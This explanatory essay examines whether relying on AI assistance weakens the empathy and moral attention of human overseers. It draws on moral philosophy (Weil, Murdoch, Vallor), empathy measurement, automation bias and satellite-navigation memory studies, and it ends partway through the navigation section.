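# Does constant AI assistance dull the empathy and moral attention of human overseers?

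## What is the worry, and what do empathy and moral attention mean?

Human oversight of AI means that a person reviews, approves, corrects or stops what an AI system does. Overseers increasingly get help from AI themselves, such as a summary of the file, a recommendation or a drafted reply. This help saves time, but the worry is that overseers who rely on it all day may come to notice less about the people their decisions affect, and to care less about them. Few studies have measured empathy in working overseers over months or years. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other groups, such as drivers using satellite navigation or doctors using diagnostic software, and applies to overseers only by inference.

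In an invented but ordinary case, a benefits officer opens a queue of claims each morning. For each claim, an AI system has read the file, written a short summary and drafted a letter of refusal, and the officer either approves the letter or sends it back. One claimant is about to lose her payments because she missed an appointment. The summary reads "no good reason given". A hospital discharge note on the fourth page of the attachments has the same date as the appointment.

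An officer with good moral attention wonders, unprompted, why someone who needs the money would skip the appointment, and tries to find out. An officer whose attention has faded approves the letter. This second officer need not be cruel, and if asked would readily agree that a hospital stay excuses a missed appointment, but no longer wonders about the reason without being prompted.

The worry is really a chain of four claims:

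1. AI assistance changes what people practise or attend to. (The officer reads summaries and no longer reads claimants' own letters.)
2. That change lowers their empathy or their moral attention.
3. The loss carries over into oversight work, if it began somewhere else.
4. Oversight judgements get worse as a result.

Any of these four claims could be false even if the others are true. The officer might still read every attachment, or use the saved hour to phone claimants. They might read far fewer letters and care just as much as before. Someone who lets a chatbot write their birthday messages may have become lazy about friends but stayed scrupulous at work, so the loss, though real, doesn't affect how they handle claims. And an officer with less empathy may decide just as well, since researchers dispute whether empathy improves judgement. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given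 the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%.

Bad oversight is also weak evidence that AI assistance has dulled an overseer's empathy. An officer whose empathy is intact can still approve the wrong letter because the quota allows ninety seconds a file, or because of automation bias. Automation bias means following a system's output, or assuming nothing is wrong because the system raised no alert, when available evidence shows otherwise.

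This dulling can also happen without AI. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) describes a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s who reviewed reports on the Pinto, a small car whose petrol tank ruptured when another vehicle hit it from behind at more than 30 mph. The evidence included photographs of a burnt-out car in which several people had died, and he voted against a recall. He later wrote that when he started the job, concern for human well-being used to wake him at night, but that over time thinking about people's lives became "a fairly removed, dispassionate process". This is one man's recollection, but it closely resembles what people fear will happen to overseers assisted by AI. Any study of these overseers therefore needs a comparison group doing the same job unassisted, because otherwise it may only be measuring the effects of the job.

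### What "empathy" covers

The psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." Four meanings matter here.

Cognitive empathy, which psychologists also call perspective-taking, is working out what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feelings, as when the officer reads a frightened letter and tenses up. Empathic concern is caring about the welfare of someone in need, whether or not one shares their feelings. Many writers treat compassion as the same thing as empathic concern, though the word usually adds a wish to relieve the suffering. Davis and his co-authors put sympathy and compassion under a single heading, alongside perspective taking and "vicarious affect", their term for affective empathy.

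They also warn against the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. This matters a good deal for the four-claim chain, because a study that finds less perspective-taking among users of some tool is not direct evidence about whether those users care. A person can have either one without the other. An officer might understand precisely how a refusal will feel and not care, or care very much and have no idea what the claimant's week looks like.

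More feeling isn't automatically better, either. *Empathy as an Essential Skill of Interprofessional Collaboration in Healthcare* (Papachristou, Koukouli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 articles, notes that empathy need not lead to helping, since distress and overload can make people avoid the sufferer. An officer who finds the letters unbearable may stop opening them. The hospital note seems to require mainly cognitive empathy (imagining why she didn't turn up), and empathic concern supplies the reason to bother.

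### Attention in Weil and Murdoch

Moral attention is noticing, without being prompted, the morally important features of a situation, above all who could be harmed or wronged. The idea owes most to the French philosopher Simone Weil (1909–1943). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone Weil* explains that, for Weil, attending to someone means suspending one's own thought and leaving it empty, ready to receive the other person as they are. She called this a "negative effort". She thought that people who search for an answer are eager to fill the gap and settle too quickly on something false. Her model was the Good Samaritan, who turns his attention to an anonymous injured man. His help follows almost automatically from that attention.

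The online magazine Seen & Unseen quotes Weil as writing that loving one's neighbour simply means being able to ask "What are you going through?", and so recognising that the sufferer is more than "a unit in a collection". A claims queue is, by design, such a collection, and a ready-made draft supplies an answer where Weil wanted people to keep their minds open.

Weil also had a theory of how people acquire this capacity. Morgan (2020), in *Simone Weil's 'Reflections on the Right Use of School Studies'*, sets out Weil's claim that schoolwork in any subject builds the power of attention, even when the pupil never solves the problem: "Never in any case whatever is a genuine effort of the attention wasted." If she was right, working hard at geometry makes a person better at attending to other things, and a natural extension is that people lose some of this training when a tool saves them the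 effort. This is an early version of the carry-over claim. But Weil argued from faith and her years as a teacher, and did not test the idea. She also required pupils to do the exercises solely for the sake of prayer, so her claim would not cover skimming benefit files against the clock.

The British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) borrowed the word "attention" from Weil and dropped the theology. She used it to mean "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Her example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* retells, is a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, brusque, vulgar and juvenile, but never lets it show. Murdoch then supposes that D moves away or dies, so M can no longer treat her well or badly. On reflection, M recognises that she has been jealous and snobbish, tries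 to look at D afresh, and over time comes to see her as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch argues that M has been morally active even though her outward behaviour has not changed.

If attention can improve with no outward sign, it can presumably fade the same way. On a day when every drafted refusal is correct, an officer who still pays attention to each case will approve the same letters as one who has stopped. The difference shows only when a file contains something that makes the refusal wrong, such as a hospital note.

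Murdoch describes several ways attention can fail. A person may not notice that the situation calls for it. They may notice, but resentment or self-absorption keeps them from focusing on the other person. Or they may focus on the other person and still see their own fantasy. AI assistance bears most obviously on the failure to notice. "I can only choose within the world I can see," Murdoch wrote, and a summary determines much of what the officer can see. She put most of the blame on the ego, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises her for neglecting outside influences, such as stereotypes that people absorb without choosing to. A distorted picture of someone can also come from outside, as the phrase "no good reason given" does.

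For Murdoch, moral attention requires more than accurate information. Julius King, a character in one of her novels, sees other people's vanities clearly and uses what he sees to hurt them.

### Moral sensitivity and moral attentiveness

The American psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components: moral sensitivity (recognising that a situation raises a moral issue), moral judgement (working out which action is right), moral motivation (putting that action ahead of one's other aims) and moral character (carrying it through). Rest defined sensitivity as awareness of how one's actions affect others and of the responses available. The components need not occur in strict order, and being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at another. In one study that Jordan reviews, dental students' sensitivity scores correlated with their moral judgement scores at 0.51 among first-years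 and at a statistically insignificant 0.24 among third-years. An officer could therefore reason well about moral questions and still miss the hospital note.

Those students took the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test. They observed a dentist dealing with a patient, then took over the dentist's role and explained what they would recommend and why. Raters scored which ethical issues they had picked up. Third-years did better than first-years, which suggests that professional education raises sensitivity, though not that disuse lowers it again. Another study in Jordan's review indicates how much people ordinarily notice. Viewers watched a news story about a hit-and-run accident and then discussed it in open-ended interviews. On average, they mentioned 1.74 of the six affected parties and 3.63 of the 11 ethical issues the researchers had listed. Because unassisted people miss most of what is there,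 an officer with an AI summary should be compared with an officer without one, not with someone who notices everything.

Testing whether people notice a moral issue is awkward, because the word "ethical" in a question alerts them to it. Schmocker, Tanner and colleagues (2021) avoided the word in *Moral sensitivity in business*. They gave German and Swiss employees short workplace problems and asked them to rate the importance of various considerations, half of them moral, such as fairness, and half commercial. Moral and commercial scores rose together slightly, so people who gave more weight to business did not give less to morals. But a respondent who reads a statement about fairness no longer has to notice that fairness is at stake. The test measures how much weight people give a moral consideration once someone has pointed it out, and the lunchtime officer gets that part right.

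The same study found that empathic concern strongly predicted moral sensitivity (standardised coefficient 0.70). This is some evidence that the two rise and fall together, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily, because just before respondents rated the moral considerations, they had rated sentences that name the potential victims, such as one about wanting "to protect other applicants".

Reynolds (2008), in *Moral attentiveness*, instead measured a general trait, the extent to which a person "chronically perceives and considers" morality in everyday experience. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven of the statements are about perceiving moral matters and five are about reflecting on them. Across five studies with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, scores on the scale were associated with moral awareness, moral conduct and how people recalled moral behaviour.

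The perceiving items are hard to interpret for this question. One of them, as reproduced in Auburn University's *Moral Attentiveness Self-Assessment*, is "In a typical day, I face several ethical dilemmas." A benefits officer who disagrees might have a quiet caseload, or might have stopped seeing the dilemmas. When Schmocker and colleagues gave 196 people both their workplace problems and Reynolds's scale, the correlations were −0.02 and 0.07, effectively nothing, so a result on one measure can't substitute for a result on the other. They suggest that the measures don't correlate because their problems are tied to particular situations, while Reynolds's scale is abstract.

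### How researchers measure empathy

The usual questionnaire is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which Davis (1980) developed. It has four subscales of seven items each:

| Subscale | What respondents report |
| --- | --- |
| Perspective taking | Spontaneously adopting other people's points of view |
| Empathic concern | Warmth, compassion and concern for others |
| Personal distress | Their own anxiety in response to others' negative experiences |
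| Fantasy | Identifying with characters in films, novels and plays |

Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* has separate subscales for empathic concern, personal distress and fantasy. A typical empathic concern item mentions "tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me". A fall in personal distress might even help an overseer, and a fall in fantasy hardly matters to a claimant, so a report that "empathy fell" needs checking to see which subscale changed.

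Tests of empathic accuracy measure ability more directly. In the standard version, researchers film a person in conversation, and the person then reports what they were thinking and feeling at particular moments. Others watch the film and guess those thoughts and feelings, and researchers score how well the guesses match the reports.

Scores on these tests correlate only weakly with scores on the questionnaires. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants. Self-reported cognitive empathy explained about 1% of the variation in performance on behavioural tasks (a correlation of roughly 0.1). Self-reported affective empathy predicted performance about as well, even though the tasks measure cognitive empathy.

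The questionnaires have some value because they record how often people try to take another's perspective, rather than how well they succeed, and a large part of the worry is that overseers will stop trying. But self-report is a particularly poor way to study this question. People whose attention has faded can't easily report it, because they don't remember what they failed to notice. An officer may also give the answers they think a caring professional should give.

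Behaviour is better evidence. In a laboratory, researchers can see whether participants give up time or money to help someone. For the officer, the equivalents would be opening the attachments, phoning the claimant or sending a draft back. Helping is ambiguous too, because people help out of duty or habit as well as concern, but it at least affects the claimant.

Ratings by patients or clients are useful when they meet the person they are rating, but work badly for an officer who only approves letters. People often rate AI-written replies as more empathic than human ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science, though the system feels nothing. A claimant who found her refusal letter kind would be rating the AI's draft, and her rating might not reflect the officer's state of mind.

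### Three time scales

"Dulls" could mean three different things. A momentary effect lasts only while the tool is in use. The officer misses the hospital note when the summary is on screen, but would have found it without the summary. A carry-over effect lasts for a while afterwards. After a morning of approving drafts, the officer also skims an unassisted file, but is back to normal by the next day. A lasting loss is a loss of ability. When the system goes down after two years, the officer reads the whole file with real effort and still doesn't wonder about the appointment. Philosophers who write about moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill through lack of practice, mean this third kind.

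*Chinese insurance agents in “bad barrels”* describes Reynolds's distinction between moral awareness and moral sensitivity. Moral awareness is recognising that a particular situation has moral content, and moral sensitivity is the ability to recognise it. A momentary effect lowers awareness without changing sensitivity.

An hour-long experiment can detect a momentary effect, and a brief carry-over if the researchers take the tool away and keep testing, but not a lasting loss. To detect a lasting loss, researchers would have to test people before they get the tool and again months later with it switched off, and compare them with similar people who never had it.

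A momentary effect can still do harm. If the tool is on all day, the claimant with the discharge note loses her money whether or not the officer could have done better without it. The time scale matters mostly because it affects the remedy. An agency could deal with a momentary effect by changing what appears on the screen, but after a lasting loss it would have to retrain the officer.

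## How could assistance weaken or strengthen attention to other people?

Suppose a benefits officer misses more hospital notes after two years with an AI system than before. They may have lost their skill at reading files, or the screen may be drawing their attention elsewhere. They may feel that the decision now belongs partly to the system, see a category where they used to see a claimant, or simply have seen too many claims. These explanations predict different results when someone switches the system off. Assistance could also make the officer more attentive, partly for the same reasons it could make them less so.

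Most of this is still theory. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual papers and narrative reviews dominate the work on moral deskilling. The arguments are still useful for working out what a study would have to measure.

### Loss of practice

The best-known argument for moral deskilling comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, set it out for soldiers, and in 2015 she extended it to social media and care robots. It runs roughly as follows:

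1. Acting well reliably takes moral skill, which means seeing what a situation calls for and knowing how to respond. Good intentions aren't enough.
2. People acquire this skill through repeated practice, with feedback on how they did.
3. Machines that take over morally weighty tasks remove occasions for that practice.
4. Nothing else makes up for the lost occasions.
5. So newcomers never develop the skill, and people who had it gradually lose it.

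*Rituals and Machines* (2019) reconstructs the 2015 version and illustrates the first two premises with nursing. A nurse has to know what a patient needs and how to provide it in a way that comforts that particular patient. Nurses learn the second through experience with patients, so a robot that did all the caring would remove the means of learning to care.

Vallor argues that approving decisions exercises a much narrower skill than making them, so the third premise can apply even to overseers who approve or reject every decision. Operators of some weapons systems have a fraction of a second to veto an attack, and military planners have imagined one person supervising dozens or hundreds of drones. She also asks how such a supervisor would become qualified. A person needs experience making similar decisions before their judgment is worth listening to when they overrule one, and in her scenario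 people no longer make those decisions. In the benefits office, the officers who trained before the system arrived can probably tell when a refusal is wrong, but their replacements will have learned the job by approving drafts.

For the fourth premise, Vallor argues that textbooks can't replace practice, and she doubts that simulators have enough "situational richness and moral gravity". This is the weakest premise, because people make moral decisions outside work too. She also qualifies the conclusion by calling it "an empirical question" whether a given technology deskills its users, and an organisation could cause the same deskilling with decision trees on paper.

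Humanising Machine Intelligence's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a project plan from the Australian National University, describes another way the same loss could happen. In its example, an AI replaces a country's high court and gives verdicts without reasons. Lawyers would get better at predicting the verdicts and worse at thinking through the cases. An officer could likewise become very good at guessing which drafts their manager will accept without getting any practice at noticing claimants.

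Loss of practice should take months or years to show, and it should persist after the tool is removed. It would seriously weaken the argument if, with the system off, officers who had used it for two years found as many hospital notes as similar officers who had never used it. The closest measurement comes from bowel examinations. Budzyń and colleagues found in 2025 that experienced doctors' rate of detecting adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance became routine. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the evidence contested, since the study covered only 19 doctors and the patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. Spotting growths is also quite a different task from wondering about a missed appointment.

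*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes deskilling as the most visible harm of its kind, because trainees start to fail assessments they used to pass. It also describes deskilling as the simplest to fix in principle, by restoring the practice. A loss of moral attention is harder to detect, because nobody tested the officer's moral attention before the system arrived, so there is no earlier score to compare.

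The skill most at risk may be the one that agencies always hand over to AI first. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises this possibility and says there is no sure way to prevent it, because people should want to use a system that frees up a lot of judgement. Reading claimants' letters, for example, is slow, so it's an obvious task to automate.

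### Attention drawn to the screen

A tool can also change what an officer notices without affecting any skill. People tend to give a task only as much attention as it requires, and a file with a good summary seems to require less. An officer who reads three lines that make sense sees no reason to open the fourth page of the attachments. The effect should end when the summary is removed. This explanation would be wrong if officers with a summary found as many problems in the rest of the file as officers without one.

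The philosophers Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, have worked out in some detail what can go wrong when software directs attention. They write about recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and articles that a platform shows each user. They argue that directing one's attention well is itself a moral skill, and that people can fail at it in four ways. Their example is a small child struggling in shallow water. A swimmer might:

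- not look at her at all;
- look, but stay too absorbed in their lap time to respond quickly;
- have to force themselves to keep watching, when the sight should have gripped them;
- watch closely, but only because they are her babysitter and fear legal trouble.

On their view, a swimmer who saves the child has still done the right thing, but the rescue reflects better on some swimmers than on others.

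Schuster and Lazar object that platforms design recommender systems to maximise engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and the most engaging post is often not the one that matters most. A user whose friend is depressed after a divorce may see celebrity gossip instead of the friend's posts. They think there would be a problem even if the system reliably showed the friend's posts. Someone who reads the posts only because they appear in the feed will forget the friend when they stop appearing, and at some point is no longer really a friend. They also make a deskilling claim, borrowed from Vallor, that people who let a feed choose for them all day get less practice at choosing for themselves. They add that moralised posts attract more engagement than neutral ones, so feeds may also train people to respond strongly to the wrong things.

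The point about engagement mostly doesn't apply to overseers, since nobody designs a benefits summary to keep officers reading longer. An agency might well design it for speed, though, which also isn't the same as what matters to the claimant. The point about the friend applies directly, and it suggests testing whether the officer still wonders about the appointment when the summary is taken away.

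The deskilling claim has the least support. Schuster and Lazar acknowledge that their evidence is "indirect and correlative", and say that platforms have not given independent researchers the access they would need to gather better evidence. They argue that deskilling on the feed carries over to the rest of life largely by analogy with sedentary jobs, which are bad for a person's general fitness. The analogy is plausible, but it assumes that attention works like fitness.

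### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" between people and their actions. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes this as a form of psychological distancing. A moral buffer is an object or procedure, such as an automated recommendation, that makes it less clear who is responsible. Cummings distinguishes it from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for switching off one's own moral objections in order to behave badly. A moral buffer requires no bad intention, though it can make disengagement easier. One of her examples is a program for planning military strikes whose help feature is a cheerful-looking dog.

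The idea combines a shift of responsibility with an increase in distance, and these could happen separately.

Cummings illustrates the shift of responsibility with APACHE, hospital software that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers wanted doctors to treat it as a consultant. She suggests a hypothetical case in which its forecasts keep proving accurate, and overworked staff may start following it by default and feel that the computer decided to end life support. Her evidence that people assign responsibility to computers includes interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. But people who blame a computer may still blame themselves just as much as before. Empathy offloading, or making less effort to empathise because an AI system seems able to do it, would be a similar shift in who does the caring.

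In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, the philosophers Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak automation bias, where a person follows the system without checking readily available evidence, from strong automation bias, where the person knows about contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. They regard weak bias as something like negligence and strong bias as deference to a supposed authority. If the summary has only drawn the officer's attention away from the discharge note, the officer never opens it. If the officer feels less responsible for the decision, they may read the note and still approve the refusal, assuming the system has taken it into account. A log of opened attachments would only partly separate these explanations, because an officer who feels less responsible may also not bother to look.

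A shift of responsibility probably depends a lot on current working arrangements. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that Cummings describes, participants in a flight simulation who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors from automation bias. If making officers answerable for each refusal changed nothing, this mechanism would look doubtful.

Cummings cites the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s as evidence of the effect of distance. An experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner", who was secretly working with the experimenter, for mistakes in a memory test. Cummings reports that 70% of participants refused when they could see the learner, but only 35% when he was remote. Milgram thought that participants in the remote condition knew about the suffering only as an idea, because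 they lacked the cues that would make them feel something.

Scores and categories could remove the same cues. A label like "No good reason given" leaves out the claimant's handwriting, her apology and her daughter's name. At the extreme, this becomes objectification, or treating a person as a tool or a quantity rather than as someone with feelings and aims. The effect should wear off once the officer sees the person again. So if adding claimants' own words to the screen didn't change what officers noticed or how much they cared, that would cast doubt on this explanation.

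Milgram's result supports this only loosely, because he varied distance rather than automation and his participants had no decision aid. Benefits officers who worked from paper files were also remote from claimants, so the relevant comparison is between reading a summary and reading a letter. That difference may be much smaller than the one between reading a letter and seeing the person. Rebera and Wood (2025) offer some counterevidence from the military, arguing that the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that virtue still matters in remote warfare. But a pilot can see a person on a video feed, unlike a benefits officer looking at a risk score.

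### Repeated alerts and cases

People generally respond less to something the more often they encounter it. An officer may lie awake over the first frightened letter they read, but probably not over the four-hundredth. The Ford recall coordinator's account of becoming dispassionate fits this pattern.

AI assistance could speed up this loss of response by showing the officer more cases each day or by adding alerts. With alerts, the loss may even be sensible. If 95 of every 100 warnings are false, an officer who has learned to click past them is reacting correctly to most of them, but will also click past the five that matter. This is different from ceasing to care, although the two look the same from outside. More accurate alerts should win back the attention of an officer who has learned to ignore false ones, but wouldn't do much for an officer who has stopped caring.

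Any dulling of attention would probably carry over for hours or weeks and fade with a break from the cases. Removing the tool would not help if the cases kept arriving at the same rate. To separate the effect of alerts from the effect of volume, a study would need to give the unassisted comparison group an equal caseload. Assistance might even protect officers if it handled enough routine files that they saw fewer cases in total.

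### Is moral skill like a motor skill?

Much of the argument that assistance causes a lasting loss of moral skill rests on comparing moral skill with practical skills. Schuster and Lazar give the example of a bicycle mechanic who learns by trial and error, checking the work against standards such as whether the chain rubs. They think moral learning is similar. For example, a young child who stares at a person in a wheelchair learns not to from instructions and from how people react.

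The comparison is weaker for an officer who works alone with files. A mechanic hears the chain rub within seconds, but an officer who wrongly refuses a claim may never find out. Even years of unassisted work may therefore have given the officer plenty of repetition but very little feedback. On Vallor's second premise, such an officer never had the right conditions for acquiring the skill, and would have less to lose than the argument supposes. Motivation also matters more to attention than to playing the piano. A pianist who can't be bothered to play is still a pianist, but someone who could notice a claimant's trouble and can't be bothered to has already lost most of what matters here. Restoring practice might do little for an officer who has lost interest, even if it could restore a pianist's technique.

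Philosophers also disagree about whether moral judgement needs practical experience. Humanising Machine Intelligence considers whether people could learn it purely intellectually, but expects to reject that view, because someone who has never dealt with a kind of situation is unlikely to be sensitive to what matters in it. The project suggests a laboratory test in which participants make moral decisions themselves, share them with a machine or leave them entirely to the machine, and then get a chance to cheat. If participants cheated more after full automation, that would be evidence of a momentary or carry-over effect, but not of a lasting loss.

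Whether people keep their practical skills depends partly on which parts of a task they still do themselves. Green observes in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* that airlines use autopilot for the uneventful stretches of a flight and leave take-off and landing to the pilots, who therefore stay practised at the hard parts. An agency could copy this by automating simple claims and sending difficult ones to officers. But people learn to handle hard cases by handling easy ones first, a point the Australian project takes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". Green's arrangement might therefore work well for experienced officers but badly for new ones.

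### Does the rest of life supply enough practice?

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) disputes Vallor's fourth premise. Hovd says Vallor's argument makes sense only if military virtue is a special kind of virtue that soldiers can learn only in war. If military courage is a form of ordinary courage, soldiers bring most of what they need from civilian life. They have to do so anyway, because the average modern soldier sees too little combat to form a character from it. And if only war could teach the ethics of war, civilians would have no standing to oversee an army.

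Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. Vallor had cited him as a model of military virtue, and Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing, which included a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, the scouts, and an active life in the Episcopal church. By the same reasoning, a benefits officer who looks after an ageing parent and referees children's football gets moral practice every week, whatever happens at work.

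The example is not decisive. Many of the men doing the killing presumably had families and churches too, so that sort of background can't be sufficient. Thompson was also there and could see what was happening. His upbringing may explain why he acted, but if he had only received a report of a successful operation, it could not have helped the villagers.

If moral skill is general, an officer's life outside work maintains it, but a loss that begins elsewhere, for example through heavy use of social media, could spread into work. If the skill is specific to each setting, habits from social media should stay there, but caring for a parent won't protect the officer's ability to read claims. Anyone who fears both that social media habits will spread into work and that life outside work won't protect the skill has to explain why bad habits carry over between settings and good ones don't. Schuster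 and Lazar accept that the skill may be "brittle" and depend on context, which makes it harder for them to extend their argument from platforms to offline life.

### Damage to institutions

Hovd proposes instead that technology mainly harms what institutions can do, and may leave individual character intact. A champion cross-country skier from the 1970s would struggle in a modern race without having lost any ability, because skis and waxing have changed what the sport requires. Something similar can happen to an honest official. Armed drones reduced the money, personnel and political risk needed for air strikes, so governments could carry out more of them. Each strike might look acceptable alone, while people in the area lived in constant fear of the next one. An individual operator may not see that overall effect, and may lack the concepts to judge it. Hovd therefore expects ethical deskilling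 to appear in the leadership before it appears in the operators.

Suppose the system lets each officer in the benefits office decide 200 claims a day, up from a limit of 20. The agency could then cut off a whole town's payments in a week, and no one would have the job of noticing that the local food bank had run out. This could happen even if the officers were as kind as ever, so testing their empathy would not reveal the problem.

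The institutional reply also implies that some individual loss is harmless. If the agency builds a rule into the system that a hospital stay always excuses a missed appointment, it hardly matters that officers no longer remember to ask. Hovd agrees, and worries instead about the institution as a whole losing ethical knowledge. This argument holds for problems somebody has foreseen, but an institution still has to rely on a person to notice the rest. The reply therefore adds a danger to the one Vallor describes more than it removes hers. The reply would be much weaker if agencies that adopted these systems found and corrected wrongful patterns as quickly as before, even at the larger scale.

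*Rituals and Machines* takes a middle position. It objects that treating moral deskilling as a problem of skill puts the burden on individuals, as if they freely chose the tools that shape them. It prefers the Confucian idea of *li*, shared rituals that form people's attitudes through outward conduct. An agency whose officers always read the claimant's own letter before the draft would have something like such a ritual, and wouldn't depend on each officer's determination to stay attentive.

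### How assistance could strengthen attention

The simplest way for AI to help is by giving people more time for each other. Vallor, despite her worries, is positive about care robots that take over the tasks that exhaust human carers, since the carers could then concentrate on caring. For an officer, the system would fill in the forms, and the officer would spend the hour saved phoning claimants. The phone calls are the least certain step, because if the agency responds by raising the quota, the officer loses the hour and has more cases to become numb to. It's easy to check whether the tool is helping in this way by looking at what officers do with the time they save. The benefit lasts while the tool does the routine work, though the extra phone calls are also moral practice and could have an effect that outlasts the tool.

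A tool might also prompt the officer to ask a question they had overlooked. The system that wrote "no good reason given" could instead have written "there is a hospital document with the same date as the appointment". Vallor suggests giving soldiers better information about the morally important features of a battlefield, and Green imagines AI that filters out distractions and highlights ethical issues. With such help, the claimant in the example would keep her money, a large advantage over waiting for the officer's character to improve.

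Moral attention is by definition unprompted, so noticing a problem because a tool flagged it doesn't count. Prompts could also make officers worse at finding problems the tool doesn't flag, if they start to assume that no prompt means no problem. A useful experiment would therefore include some of these unflagged problems. The prompts would be a clear gain if officers who had them found the flagged problems and as many of the unflagged ones as unassisted officers did.

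Schuster and Lazar propose a more ambitious version, an "attention guardian" built on a language model. It would ask users what they care about, choose content accordingly and give reasons for its choices, which users could reject. They hope that arguing with it would keep people actively directing their own attention, but admit that users may not be willing to spend time training one.

Coaching is the mechanism most likely to have a lasting benefit. The officer decides a case alone, and the system then points out what they missed or how their refusals compare with the agency's standards. Vallor proposes similar feedback for soldiers, on how their habits and decisions fit with norms of honour, courage and restraint. Coaching relies on the same premise as her deskilling argument, that skill comes from practice with feedback. An officer who never hears about wrongful refusals gets too little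 feedback, so coaching might even leave them more skilled than they were before any AI arrived. If coached officers did no better than others once the coaching stopped, that would be evidence against a lasting benefit, and would also weaken the comparison between moral attention and practical skill.

### What each mechanism predicts without the tool

The predictions below compare officers who have used a tool for a long time with similar officers who never had it. They assume each mechanism acts alone, though it wouldn't in a real office.

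| Mechanism | On the first day without the tool | After some months without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of practice | Worse, even when trying hard | Slow recovery with practice; newcomers must learn the skill for the first time |
| Attention drawn to the screen | Back to normal | Normal |
| Responsibility shifted to the machine | Back to normal once the officer clearly decides alone | Normal |
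| People presented as scores or categories | Back to normal once the officer sees full letters or meets claimants | Normal |
| Habituation to alerts and cases | Still dulled | Recovery only if the number of cases falls |
| Damage to the institution | Officers test as normal, but the agency still misses harmful patterns | No change until someone has the job of looking for them |
| Attention freed for people | The gain mostly disappears as routine work returns | Normal, perhaps slightly better from the extra contact |
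| Prompts for overlooked questions | The gain disappears; possibly worse if officers wait for prompts | Normal |
| Coaching | Better | Still better, fading slowly without feedback |

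## What does satellite navigation show about abilities people stop using?

Few researchers have taken AI away from working overseers after a couple of years to see what they can still do, so satellite navigation is the usual substitute for that experiment. Drivers who have satnav on every trip can go for years without planning a route, because it does the whole task, from choosing the roads to announcing the turns. Navigation is also much easier to test than moral attention, because researchers can put someone in an unfamiliar place, switch the satnav off and compare the person's answers with a map.

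### What drivers notice while the satnav is on

In *Driver-Passenger Collaboration as a basis for Human-Machine Interface Design*, Antrobus, Burnett and Krehl sent 32 drivers round a ten-minute route in Coventry, England. Sixteen followed a satnav, and the other 16 followed directions from a colleague in the passenger seat who had studied the route. Nobody told the drivers that their memory would be tested. Afterwards, each driver sorted 24 photographs of junctions and landmarks, half from the route and half from elsewhere in the city. Drivers with a passenger recognised about 84% of the scenes they had passed, compared with about 72% for satnav drivers. They also wrongly picked fewer scenes from elsewhere and were better at putting photographs of the route in order. Both groups made very few wrong turns, with no significant difference between them.

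So the drivers who used satnav reached their destination just as well but took in less on the way. The same could be true of an officer who approves a series of correct drafts.

The passengers kept the drivers company, but they also gave different directions from the satnav. They mentioned landmarks about four times a trip on average, while the satnav's spoken directions never included any. Antrobus and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which adding landmarks to recorded directions helped drivers learn a route, so much of the benefit may come from the wording rather than from having a person there. That would help the benefits office, where rewording a summary is much easier than giving every officer a well-informed colleague. More detail isn't always welcome, though. One driver told the passenger, "You're confusing me now… I just need the high level."

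Ethnographic work with satnav users, published in 2008, found that drivers disengaged from their surroundings but also found new ways to engage with them. This is about the closest navigation research comes to studying attention to other people, and the connection is weak. The Coventry photographs tested memory for junctions and landmarks, and missing a landmark doesn't wrong anyone. The satnav drivers also learned less about only one route, on one day, while using the device, which doesn't necessarily mean they lost any ability.

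### Do regular users lose the ability?

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) looked for a longer-term effect in 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They interviewed the drivers to estimate their lifetime hours of satnav use, then tested them in two virtual mazes with no navigation aid.

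In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. Drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. Some people learn where the object is relative to the landscape, such as a bit to the right of the pyramids. Others learn a response, such as "when I see the pyramids, go left". The researchers then rearranged the pairs so that the learned response led people down the wrong path, but knowing the object's position still worked. Following a satnav is a lot like learning responses, so Dahmani and Bohbot expected heavy satnav users to do worse on the rearranged pairs.

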